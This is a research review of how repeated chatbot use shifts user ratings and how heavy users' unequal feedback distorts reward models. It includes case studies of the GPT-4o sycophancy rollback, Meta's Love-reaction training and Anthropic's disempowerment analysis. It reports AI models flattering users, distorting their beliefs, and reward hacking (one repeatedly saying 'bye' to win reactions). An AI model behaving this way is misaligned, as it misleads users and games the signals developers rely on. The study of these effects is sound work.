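In a shorter paper on the same participants, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, also report ratings of warmth. These rose by an estimated 0.017 points per day, compared with 0.029 for helpfulness, and only the rise in helpfulness was statistically reliable. However, the margins of error overlap widely and 19 people are too few to detect a modest difference, so the results don't show that the two ratings rose at different rates.

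### An early test of the novelty explanation

In *Not Just Novelty*, Long, Gero and Chilton (2024) looked for a novelty effect among computer science researchers who used a GPT-4 tool to write opening posts for social media threads about technical topics. The tool divided the work into seven steps, and users could edit the prompts it sent to GPT-4 in the first six. Of the 13 people recruited, one left after the first day for personal reasons, and the other 12 each wrote ten posts over three weeks.

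In interviews, participants said it took them about four sessions on average to understand the tool fully. They rated its usefulness at an average of 5.47 out of 7 before that point and 6.32 after it, which Long and colleagues interpret as evidence against a novelty effect.

The comparison probably exaggerates the rise. One participant, whose theoretical topics suited the tool badly, never came to understand it fully, so the researchers counted all ten of that person's sessions among the 57 "before" sessions. The others decided in retrospect when they had come to understand the tool, and may have picked the moment when it started to work well for them.

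Grouping the ratings by date avoids both problems and shows a much smaller rise, from 5.82 in the first session to 6.03 in the second week and 6.06 in the third. With 12 people, that rise could be chance, but ratings did not fall sharply within three weeks. The first-session average was higher than the 5.47 average for all sessions before people felt familiar with the tool. Ratings may have dipped after an enthusiastic start and then recovered, or the participant whom the tool suited badly may have pulled down the 5.47 average.

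The ratings of individual features are better evidence of why usefulness rose. Participants rated prompt editing at 5.07 before they were familiar with the tool and 5.87 afterwards, while their ratings of the seven steps did not reliably change. Growing trust or lower standards should have raised the ratings of every feature, so this suggests that participants had learned to use the prompts. However, these figures rely on the same dividing line between unfamiliar and familiar use, and participants may also have improved at writing such posts. A comparison group that wrote ten posts without the tool would have shown how much practice alone contributed.

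### Few people kept up a companion chatbot

All three studies paid their participants, so none could show whether people would have continued without payment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, checked this four weeks after their own trial ended. They had randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. About 15% dropped out, leaving 155.

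Sixty-five people from each group answered the follow-up. Fourteen of those assigned to Replika (22%) said they had used it after the trial, compared with 40 of those assigned to word games (62%). Six people were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing word games.

Missing answers can't easily explain the gap. If everyone who finished the trial but skipped the follow-up had kept using Replika in one group and given up word games in the other, the shares still using them would be 35% for Replika and 52% for word games. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group was much keener on its task from the start.

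The result is evidence against assuming that repeated chatbot use forms a habit. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial expressed sadness when their conversations ended, but that doesn't necessarily mean they would have gone back. Word games are a demanding comparison, though, because a new puzzle each day gives players a reason to return. A product can be less habit-forming than Wordle and still form habits. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion. People who install one for company may be much more likely to keep using it, and a sample of 65 would contain few of them.

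Other trials of similar length had mixed results on attachment. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, and felt less socially attracted to it as the weeks passed. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week 2025 study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people encouraged to talk to modern chatbots about their feelings became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

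### Why ratings might rise

In the studies of relationship advice, PAIR and the writing tool, the researchers followed nearly the same people from beginning to end, so the average rating could not rise merely because dissatisfied people dropped out. Dropout can still make a rise look larger than it would have been among everyone who started.

In the relationship-advice trial, usefulness ratings from the 992 people analysed rose by about 0.56 points over the five sessions. Even if ratings from the other 115 had each fallen by a full point, the average rise would still have been about 0.4. The PAIR result is much more fragile. An average fall of 0.76 points among the five people who withdrew would have cancelled the 0.2-point rise in helpfulness ratings among the 19 who stayed. Dropout should matter more on a real product, where nobody pays users to continue, than in any of these studies.

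Users may get better replies because they learn to ask better questions. The writing-tool study offers the clearest evidence of this, and nine of the 19 PAIR users said they had adapted their wording or approach. One user couldn't tell whether PAIR had improved or whether, in the user's words, "I interacted with it better". In the relationship-advice trial, people revealed more about themselves with each session, even to the version without memory. This may have helped it give more specific advice within each conversation.

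Individual Bing Copilot users, by contrast, changed their behaviour only slightly over several months. Users may have less to learn with a general assistant than with a tool that has six editable prompts. Small changes in wording could also improve replies without affecting broad measures such as sentence length.

With use, people's expectations of a system may change or fall. One PAIR user switched from seeking empathy to seeking practical suggestions and left the conversations feeling better. Another came to accept replies that were almost identical. After five days of relationship advice, participants were more accepting of people sharing intimate details with AI or having friendships with it, so their idea of what a chatbot is for may have shifted. None of these studies can rule out a change in standards, because participants rated their own conversations, which differed from one session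 to the next.

Users' growing willingness to act on relationship advice suggests that they came to trust the chatbot more, but they only stated an intention. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that those who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. Use may build trust, or people who already trust ChatGPT may use it more.

Trust may also be higher just after a conversation than it is later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people re-rated 71 of their own chatbot conversations an average of 44 hours later. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. Some had since checked the answer or seen its results. The sample was very small, and the overall decline was barely statistically significant. Still, the studies of relationship advice, PAIR and the writing tool all collected ratings right after use, when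 people had had little chance to find out whether the help was good.

Quan and colleagues later asked some participants what had happened with PAIR's suggestions. Of 44 answers, 24 described trying a suggestion with a good result, and eight described not trying it. This suggests that at least some of the suggestions helped, though the researchers did not examine whether later suggestions worked better than earlier ones.

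If repeat users give higher ratings because they ask better questions, they may be getting better replies, in which case the ratings are accurate. But if they have lowered their standards or trust answers they haven't checked, their high ratings hide faults that a first-time user might have marked down. A reward model trained on ratings of single replies would then learn to overlook those faults.

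### Enjoyment and usefulness compared

Ratings of usefulness or helpfulness rose or held steady in every study here that tracked them. The evidence on enjoyment comes mainly from Kirk and colleagues. PAIR's warmth rating is the closest measure in the other studies, but it covers the companion's manner, not how much people enjoyed using it.

The changes that can be compared as a share of the rating scale are small, around 3 to 4% of its range. Their direction seems to depend partly on the question. A company might find that repeat users are less satisfied than first-time users if it asks whether a warm assistant is engaging, but more satisfied if it asks whether the same assistant is useful.

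| What people rated | Study | Period | Direction | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, warmer versions | Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions in a month | Fell | 3.2 points out of 100 |
| Engagement, colder versions | Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions in a month | Rose | 3.6 points out of 100 |
| Warmth | Quan and colleagues | 14 days | No reliable trend | +0.017 points a day on a 7-point scale |
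| Helpfulness | Kirk and colleagues | 20 sessions in a month | Held steady | Little change |
| Helpfulness | Quan and colleagues | 14 days | Rose | 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7 |
| Usefulness | Akbulut and colleagues | 5 daily sessions | Rose | 0.14 points per session (d = 0.12) |
| Usefulness | Long and colleagues | 10 sessions in three weeks | Rose slightly | 5.82 to 6.06 out of 7 |

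## How unequal amounts of feedback become weights in a reward model

Individual users' ratings seem to change only slightly with repeated use. But a modest difference in taste between groups of users can determine what a model learns if one group supplies most of the feedback. Standard reward model training weights every comparison equally, so someone who makes 20 comparisons has 20 times the influence of someone who makes one.

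### Two hundred comparisons from ten people

In a hypothetical example, 100 people choose between warmer and plainer replies. The 90 light users make one comparison each and choose the warmer reply 40% of the time. The 10 heavy users make 20 comparisons each and choose the warmer reply 70% of the time.

| | People | Comparisons | Choices of the warmer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 90 | 90 | 36 (40%) |
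| Heavy users | 10 | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 290 | 176 (60.7%) |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 60.7% of comparisons puts the warmer reply 0.43 points ahead. If each person had one vote, it would win 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43% and be 0.28 points behind. The favored reply changes because the heavy users, a tenth of the people, made 69% of the comparisons. It would still change if they made only five comparisons each, since the warmer reply would then win 51% of all comparisons. With four each, it would win 49%.

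The cause is the quantity that developers minimise in training, called the loss:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

Every comparison adds one term to the loss, so a person who makes 20 comparisons adds 20 terms. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss of this form for the chatbot characters on Meta's apps. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) states that its researchers treated all comparisons in their data as "of equal weight".

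A short formula gives the size of the distortion. If n is the number of comparisons a person makes and p is how often that person chooses the warmer reply, then

pooled share − one-vote-per-person share = covariance of n and p / average n

In the example, dividing the covariance of 0.513 by the average of 2.9 comparisons gives the difference of 17.7 percentage points. If heavy users had the same tastes as everyone else, the covariance would be zero and their extra comparisons would not shift the result.

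Training the assistant can then magnify a small lead in score. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the original odds of one reply over another by exp(score gap / penalty strength). If the assistant starts out equally likely to write either reply and the penalty strength is 0.1, a lead of 0.43 points for the warmer reply raises its share to about 99%, while a deficit of 0.28 points lowers it to about 6%. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the assistant can still end up almost always writing the kind of reply that wins only three comparisons in five.

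*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the same path for sycophancy, from biased comparisons to a biased reward model to a more biased assistant. According to the summary of this result in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training raises or lowers sycophancy depending on whether the starting model's more agreeable replies tend to earn higher scores.

Giving every comparison equal weight is sometimes reasonable. If heavy users also receive 20 times as many replies, the pooled share measures how often the person reading a reply would prefer the warmer one. A company that wants to please its users as often as possible could reasonably train its model on that measure. This defence is weaker if heavy users rate a larger share of the replies they receive than light users do. It fails if heavy use is a sign of dependence, because users would then gain influence over the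 model as they became more dependent.

### How uneven real feedback is

Companies rarely publish how many ratings each chatbot user leaves, but in other collections of ratings, a minority of users gives most of them. On Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate notes that add context to posts, 20% of users gave about 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 10% of raters gave 61.5% of the ratings, not far below the 69% in the example, and the most active 1% gave 23.1%. It warns that this small core has a disproportionate effect on the political map the system infers from ratings, and may not represent other raters.

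Paid data can be just as concentrated. Early in Anthropic's 2022 project, roughly 20 crowd workers accounted for about 80% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a collection from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, who completed a median of 26 conversations each, though some completed many more. A few of the volunteers who built the data set in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) contributed a large part of it. Its creators thought this probably over-represented those people's values and interests, but left the effect on models for later research.

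A test on a phone assistant provides some evidence of such an effect. Xiaobu, an assistant made by the phone company OPPO, suggests up to three things to ask when someone opens it. In *InitGen*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the language model that writes these suggestions on records of whether people clicked them. Very active users supplied a disproportionate share of the records and also clicked more often. The researchers gave less weight to groups with high click rates, then randomly assigned users to the model trained with these weights or to one trained without them.

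The weights raised the overall click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, a relative gain of 5.7%. Among people who had clicked less than average in the past, the rate rose by 9.0%, from 0.78% to 0.85%. Among the rest, it rose from 2.01% to 2.03%, which could be due to chance. The unweighted model had apparently served the less responsive users worse than necessary, with little or no benefit to the others.

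This result concerns clicks on suggestions, not judgments of replies, and the researchers trained the model on the click records without a separate reward model. They set the weights by each group's click rate, not by how many records each person supplied. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving less weight to people who click on almost anything, rather than from correcting for people who supplied too many records.

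### What a reward model learns when raters disagree

The example had only two replies, so the one that won more comparisons scored higher. The outcome is less obvious with more replies. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what happens when the data omits something that affected people's choices, which they call hidden context. Hidden context can include the rater's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the rater followed.

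They proved that a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. For a reply a, among m possible replies, it is

BC(a) = (1/m) × sum over all replies b of P(a preferred to b)

P(a preferred to b) is the share of comparisons between a and b that a wins, regardless of who made them. A reply counts as beating itself half the time. The Borda count is therefore a reply's average chance of winning. The proof uses the fact that, for each reply, the best-fitting scores predict the same total wins against all its rivals as appear in the data, apart from a small adjustment that keeps scores from becoming extreme. A reply with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

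The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. P is a share of comparisons, so users who submit more comparisons have more influence on P and therefore on the result.

A Borda count can fail to reflect how much a minority cares. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose wealthy applicants make 80% of the comparisons and lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant, while the others gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But the reply that leaves it out wins 80% of comparisons,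 so the reward model scores it 1.39 points higher. The result would be the same if poorer applicants gained 200 points, because each comparison records only which reply someone prefers, not by how much.

A minority can also win. In an example from Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. If everyone compares every pair once, the results are:

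| Colour | Wins out of 10 comparisons | People who rank it first |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 2 |
| Blue | 6 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

Three of the five voters prefer blue to red, so blue would win if green were not an option. With green included, red has the highest Borda count because all five voters rank red above green, while only three rank blue above green.

The choice of replies to compare can therefore change which one a reward model favors, even if no one's tastes change. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can do this. If developers generate many versions of one kind of reply and few of another, they may change the result without noticing.

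Under the Borda count, a strongly attached user who desperately wants a warmer reply from an assistant has no more influence in a single comparison than someone who mildly but consistently prefers one. Siththaranjan and his co-authors point out that this can be a good thing, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the attached user may make many more comparisons, all of which count in the reward model's training.

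Collecting the same number of comparisons from each person would remove only the distortion caused by volume. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes equal numbers, and also that people choose more reliably when they care more. Even then, a single reward model fits the preferences of a "mythical user", and the assistant trained on it can satisfy real users much less on average than the best possible assistant would. Depending on how developers pair the replies, the ratio between the two levels of average satisfaction can have no upper limit. These are worst-case mathematical results, not estimates for any product.

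### When selection outweighs habituation

The example assumed that heavy users prefer warmer replies. Whether they do in practice depends on how much they liked warmth at the start and how much of that liking has worn off. Let p(new) be the share of comparisons in which newcomers as a whole choose the warmer reply. Let p(start) be the share among future heavy users in their first session, and p(now) the share among those same people today. Then

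p(now) − p(new) = [p(start) − p(new)] − [p(start) − p(now)]

The first bracket is the selection effect and the second is habituation. Heavy users' comparisons give relationship-seeking a higher reward than newcomers' comparisons do only if the selection effect is larger than habituation.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions' lead in engagement shrank by 62% in a month. For a rough calculation, we can assume that score gaps between replies shrink by the same proportion and that newcomers as a group choose the warmer reply 60% of the time.

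| Future heavy users' choice of the warmer reply, first session | The same people after a month | Effect on the reward for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | Lowers it |
| 70% | 58% | Lowers it slightly |
| 74% | 60% | None |
| 85% | 66% | Raises it |

Under these assumptions, selection outweighs habituation only if future heavy users choose the warmer reply more than about 74% of the time when they start. That is considerably more often than the average newcomer does, but not implausible for people who come to an assistant for company.

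Only the 62% decline in this calculation was measured, and it concerns ratings rather than choices. Kirk and colleagues couldn't measure selection because they assigned the versions at random and paid people to stay. The early differences that Hicke and Tomlinson found don't supply the missing measurement, because they concern what people asked for, not which replies they preferred.

The trial may also overstate the decline among users of a live product. People who tire of a warm assistant can leave, so those who remain may include many whose enjoyment hardly faded. That would lower the threshold of 74%. But someone who has used an assistant daily for a year has had much longer to habituate than anyone in the trial.

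### How the type of feedback changes the direction

These calculations concern choices between replies. Other kinds of feedback from the same people measure something else, so they can push a model in a different direction.

| Feedback | Likely effect on the reward for relationship-seeking | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by habituated users | Lowers it | Warmer versions lose appeal over a month | Choices change in line with ratings |
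| Choices by people who stayed because they like warmth | Raises it | Heavy users behave differently from the start | They also prefer warmer replies |
| Return visits | Raises it if attachment brings people back | Sadness at parting grows while enjoyment falls | Sadness leads to more visits |
| Continued conversations | Raises it | Conversations run longer after romantic messages | The messages cause the extra length |
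| Single-session choices by paid raters | Raises it | Warmth appeals most at first | Paid raters react like first-time users |

A return visit is the clearest case of feedback that can reward wanting without liking. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a mathematical model of a similar problem within a single session on a content platform. A session begins with a phase that the user values on reflection, which continues after each item with probability q. An impulsive phase can follow, in which the user takes "one more item" with probability p despite getting nothing worthwhile from it. If each item in the first phase is worth v and each item in either phase costs W in lost time, then

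expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1. On a platform with q = 0.9 and p = 0, people stay for 10 items on average and get a benefit of 20. On another with q = 0.8 and p = 5/6, they also stay for 10 items on average, five in each phase, but the benefit is only 5. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell the two platforms apart. Measuring return visits to an assistant has the same problem if some visits come from impulse or distress.

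The trial by Kirk and colleagues contains a hint of such a split that doesn't depend on the model's warmth. Helpfulness ratings from people who discussed emotional topics fell by 0.28 points per session relative to ratings from people who debated policy. Yet their lead in reliance, which includes wanting to discuss problems with the assistant between sessions, grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If these people also visited more often, the extra visits would count in favor of emotional conversations even as the falling ratings counted against them. The trial doesn't show whether they would have visited more, because it fixed the schedule.

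Return visits are also hard to use as a training signal, because one reply among hundreds seldom determines whether someone comes back next week. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for Ash, a mental health chatbot. They trained a model to predict many kinds of user behaviour and used it to choose the best of four candidate replies at each turn of simulated conversations.

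| How the researchers chose replies | Change in predicted retention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Predicted return visits alone | +0.78 |
| Predicted agreement from the user alone | +1.47 |
| The company's mix of 26 signals | +1.54 |

Selecting replies that users would agree with raised predicted retention more than selecting for retention itself. Predicted return visits differed little between candidate replies. The chosen reply's median advantage in predicted score was 0.010, compared with 0.140 under the company's mix of signals. A company that pursues return visits may therefore be drawn to more immediate signals that reward sycophancy. Simulated users also wrote 2.4 fewer words per message when the researchers selected for agreement. Their signs of distress decreased too, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better. Models simulated the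 users and predicted retention, and the researchers trust the order of the results but not their exact sizes.

Whether a user continues a conversation is one such nearer signal. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether someone would send another message within ten minutes, and used it, along with a model of thumbs-up reactions, to select training examples. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They lasted over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. People already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to reach such messages, so the study can't show that the messages prolonged the conversations.

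Continuation data can also be spread more unequally across users than ratings, because each message a person sends can become a data point even if they never choose to rate anything. Some people in those logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Unless developers limit how much data they take from each person, a few such users could outweigh thousands of people who tried the chatbot once.

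Paid raters reduce that problem but have their own bias, because someone who compares two replies in a new conversation never finds out whether a warm manner becomes tiresome. Nie and colleagues also showed annotators conversations from real users and asked which reply was more engaging, but reading a long conversation isn't the same as having one. Heavy users may influence even these judgments by supplying the conversations. The main sampling limits that Nie and colleagues list include a 3% cap on any one character's share of the conversations, but no cap on any one user's share.

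Prolific raters also differ somewhat from first-time users. After judging thousands of replies, they may tire of compliments and stock phrases without forming a bond with an assistant. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences as an open question.

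## What happened when models were trained on feedback from live users

When OpenAI and Meta trained models on their own users' reactions, the models became more flattering or more cheerful, and OpenAI withdrew one within days. Neither company said in its account how long those users had been using the product, so outsiders can only infer how repeat users contributed to these changes.

### The GPT-4o update

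OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

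Adding thumbs ratings to the main training signal can change which reply training favors. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on thumbs ratings. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor it.

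Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used each version. The results were favorable. The company's other tests also looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users in the trial seemed to like it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

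*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail about the A/B test. It is a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to four employees, one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating users.

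OpenAI has confirmed that usage was one of the measures in its A/B tests and that it decided to launch because users responded positively, but it didn't mention users returning daily in its posts. That detail comes from the four unnamed employees, and they described it as only one of two advantages.

If return visits did count in HH's favor, repeat users had an influence that first-time users couldn't have. Short A/B tests also overrepresent heavy users. But even someone who had used ChatGPT for years was new to HH, so the test mostly recorded first impressions of its manner. OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This fits the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a warm manner appealed most in the first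 session. The episode is better evidence that early reactions can mislead a company than that long-standing users prefer flattery.

The response to the launch also suggests that some repeat users wanted less flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the A/B testers liked HH, but that OpenAI's most vocal users hated it and complained immediately. People who discuss ChatGPT in public are probably frequent users.

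The new thumbs signal can't be the whole explanation either. OpenAI added it in April, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included the late-March version that OpenAI restored. Ratings might have affected the March version in some other way, since OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but the company doesn't say how much weight they had.

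OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it collects and uses feedback. This should reduce the influence of first impressions, but it would also give repeat users more influence over the model, because only people who stay can report long-term satisfaction.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, and said it would remove the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep GPT-4o for paying customers. He said the company would watch how many people used it while deciding how long to keep it.

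OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Only repeat users could have given this feedback, because first-time users had never used GPT-4o.

Some of the protesters were grieving. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a Harvard Gazette article, describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. The researchers compared the 30 days before and after a major update to each product. On the ChatGPT forums, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% after GPT-5's release. On the Replika forums, it rose from 13% to 38% after the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed attachment-related loss also mentioned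 mental health.

These percentages describe posts, so part of the rise may come from unhappy people starting to post and contented people stopping. Reddit users are also more likely than others to be power users, as Boles notes, so the figures don't show how a typical user felt. And someone can miss a model because it suited their work, without being dependent on it.

OpenAI says feedback from the protests also "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, their support for creative work and the controls that let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. It doesn't say whether engineers turned any complaints into preference data or simply considered them when designing the models. The case shows that attached users can influence a product directly, even if their ratings have little effect on a reward model.

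OpenAI may have made its models warmer partly because of commercial pressure, regardless of what the protesters said. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because free users count in the total but could not choose it. Despite new protests, OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). A small group of users had delayed the removal by about six months.

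### Ratings of potentially harmful Claude conversations

The protesters knowingly asked for what they wanted, but users may also reward replies without noticing that the replies harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

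The researchers searched for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, for example if Claude agrees that neighbours are plotting against them. It might replace their moral judgment, as when Claude declares a partner toxic. Or it might take over a personal decision, as when Claude writes messages to a partner and the user sends them unchanged.

Language models screened the conversations and graded each form as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the results are more reliable as broad patterns than as exact rates.

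Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three forms and in every subject area, so the difference doesn't arise only because people rate relationship advice more kindly than computer code.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when Claude had distorted their moral judgments or actions, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret. People seem to give lower ratings when they recognise the harm, which they can't do while they still hold the false belief.

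Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful one. People who seek validation may also give higher ratings in general. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations separately rather than following individuals, so they couldn't test this or compare first-time with repeat users. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, they found that disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed to rely heavily on Claude. But severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

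Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to be the only cause.

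Sharma and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The same users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude as they used it more. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or giving feedback. People may also have had fewer basic errors to complain about as the models improved.

Under the last explanation, the share of harmful conversations can rise even if those conversations don't change. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 400 are complaints about basic errors and 50 have disempowerment potential. If a better model halves the complaints, 800 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.25%.

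### Whether a preference model learns the same tastes

High approval affects a model only if a reward model learns from it. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a standard reward model (also called a preference model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each.

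The researchers drew groups of different sizes from these replies and kept the reply in each group that the preference model scored highest. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the size of the group. A larger N imitates stronger training because the reply is chosen from more candidates. The share of disempowering replies among those kept hardly changed as N grew. It would have risen if the preference model tended to score such replies higher than others, and fallen if it tended to score them lower.

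The preference model was therefore less favorable to disempowering replies than the thumbs ratings would suggest. Other training data may have offset users' approval of them. But a neutral preference model does not discourage disempowering replies that the assistant already tends to give. The test used artificial prompts, and the language model that identified disempowering replies sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently, so the test could have missed a small effect.

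### Meta's models trained on Love reactions

Meta trained a new preference model on user reactions and gave the resulting assistants to the public, whereas Anthropic tested an existing preference model. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because these predicted retention better than a thumbs-up did. The reward was therefore indirectly linked to repeat use from the start, although Meta did not train on retention itself.

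Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts predicted how often users left Love reactions well, with a correlation of 0.95.

The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the Love model, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

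| Version | Weight of the Love model | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful but not noticeably longer. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a change of tone is most likely to matter. The Love model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so it could improve the assistant's tone but not its accuracy.

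The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't leaving, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn while the user typed gibberish.

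Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on live feedback had made the assistant warmer but quicker to end a conversation. This combination resulted from when users left Love reactions, and a company that wanted to keep people talking would be unlikely to choose it.

Heavy users may have had a large effect on these results. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce roughly 1,000 Love reactions, so the moderate version's gain is 97 extra reactions and the aggressive version's is 280. Han and colleagues counted every prompt equally and treated the prompts as independent, but one heavy user can send hundreds of prompts and leave dozens of Love reactions, so the true uncertainty is larger than they calculated. Even by their calculation, the moderate version's gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to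 19%.

Meta measured retention from each user's first active day, so it could probably have trained one reward model on new users' reactions and another on long-standing users' reactions. Han and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and neither do OpenAI and Anthropic in their accounts. These cases therefore don't show how much of the effect on a model comes from repeat users.

### Two earlier warnings about engagement

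The companion-chatbot company Chai had already trained a reward model on users' engagement and used it to reject low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues reported that average conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30% in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users.

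The people in these tests were new users, so the results show that newcomers respond to such training but not whether the effect lasts. The results also suggest a feedback loop, in which a model that retains more of one kind of user gets more of its later feedback from them, and the next model fits them even better. However, longer conversations and higher retention aren't evidence of dependence.

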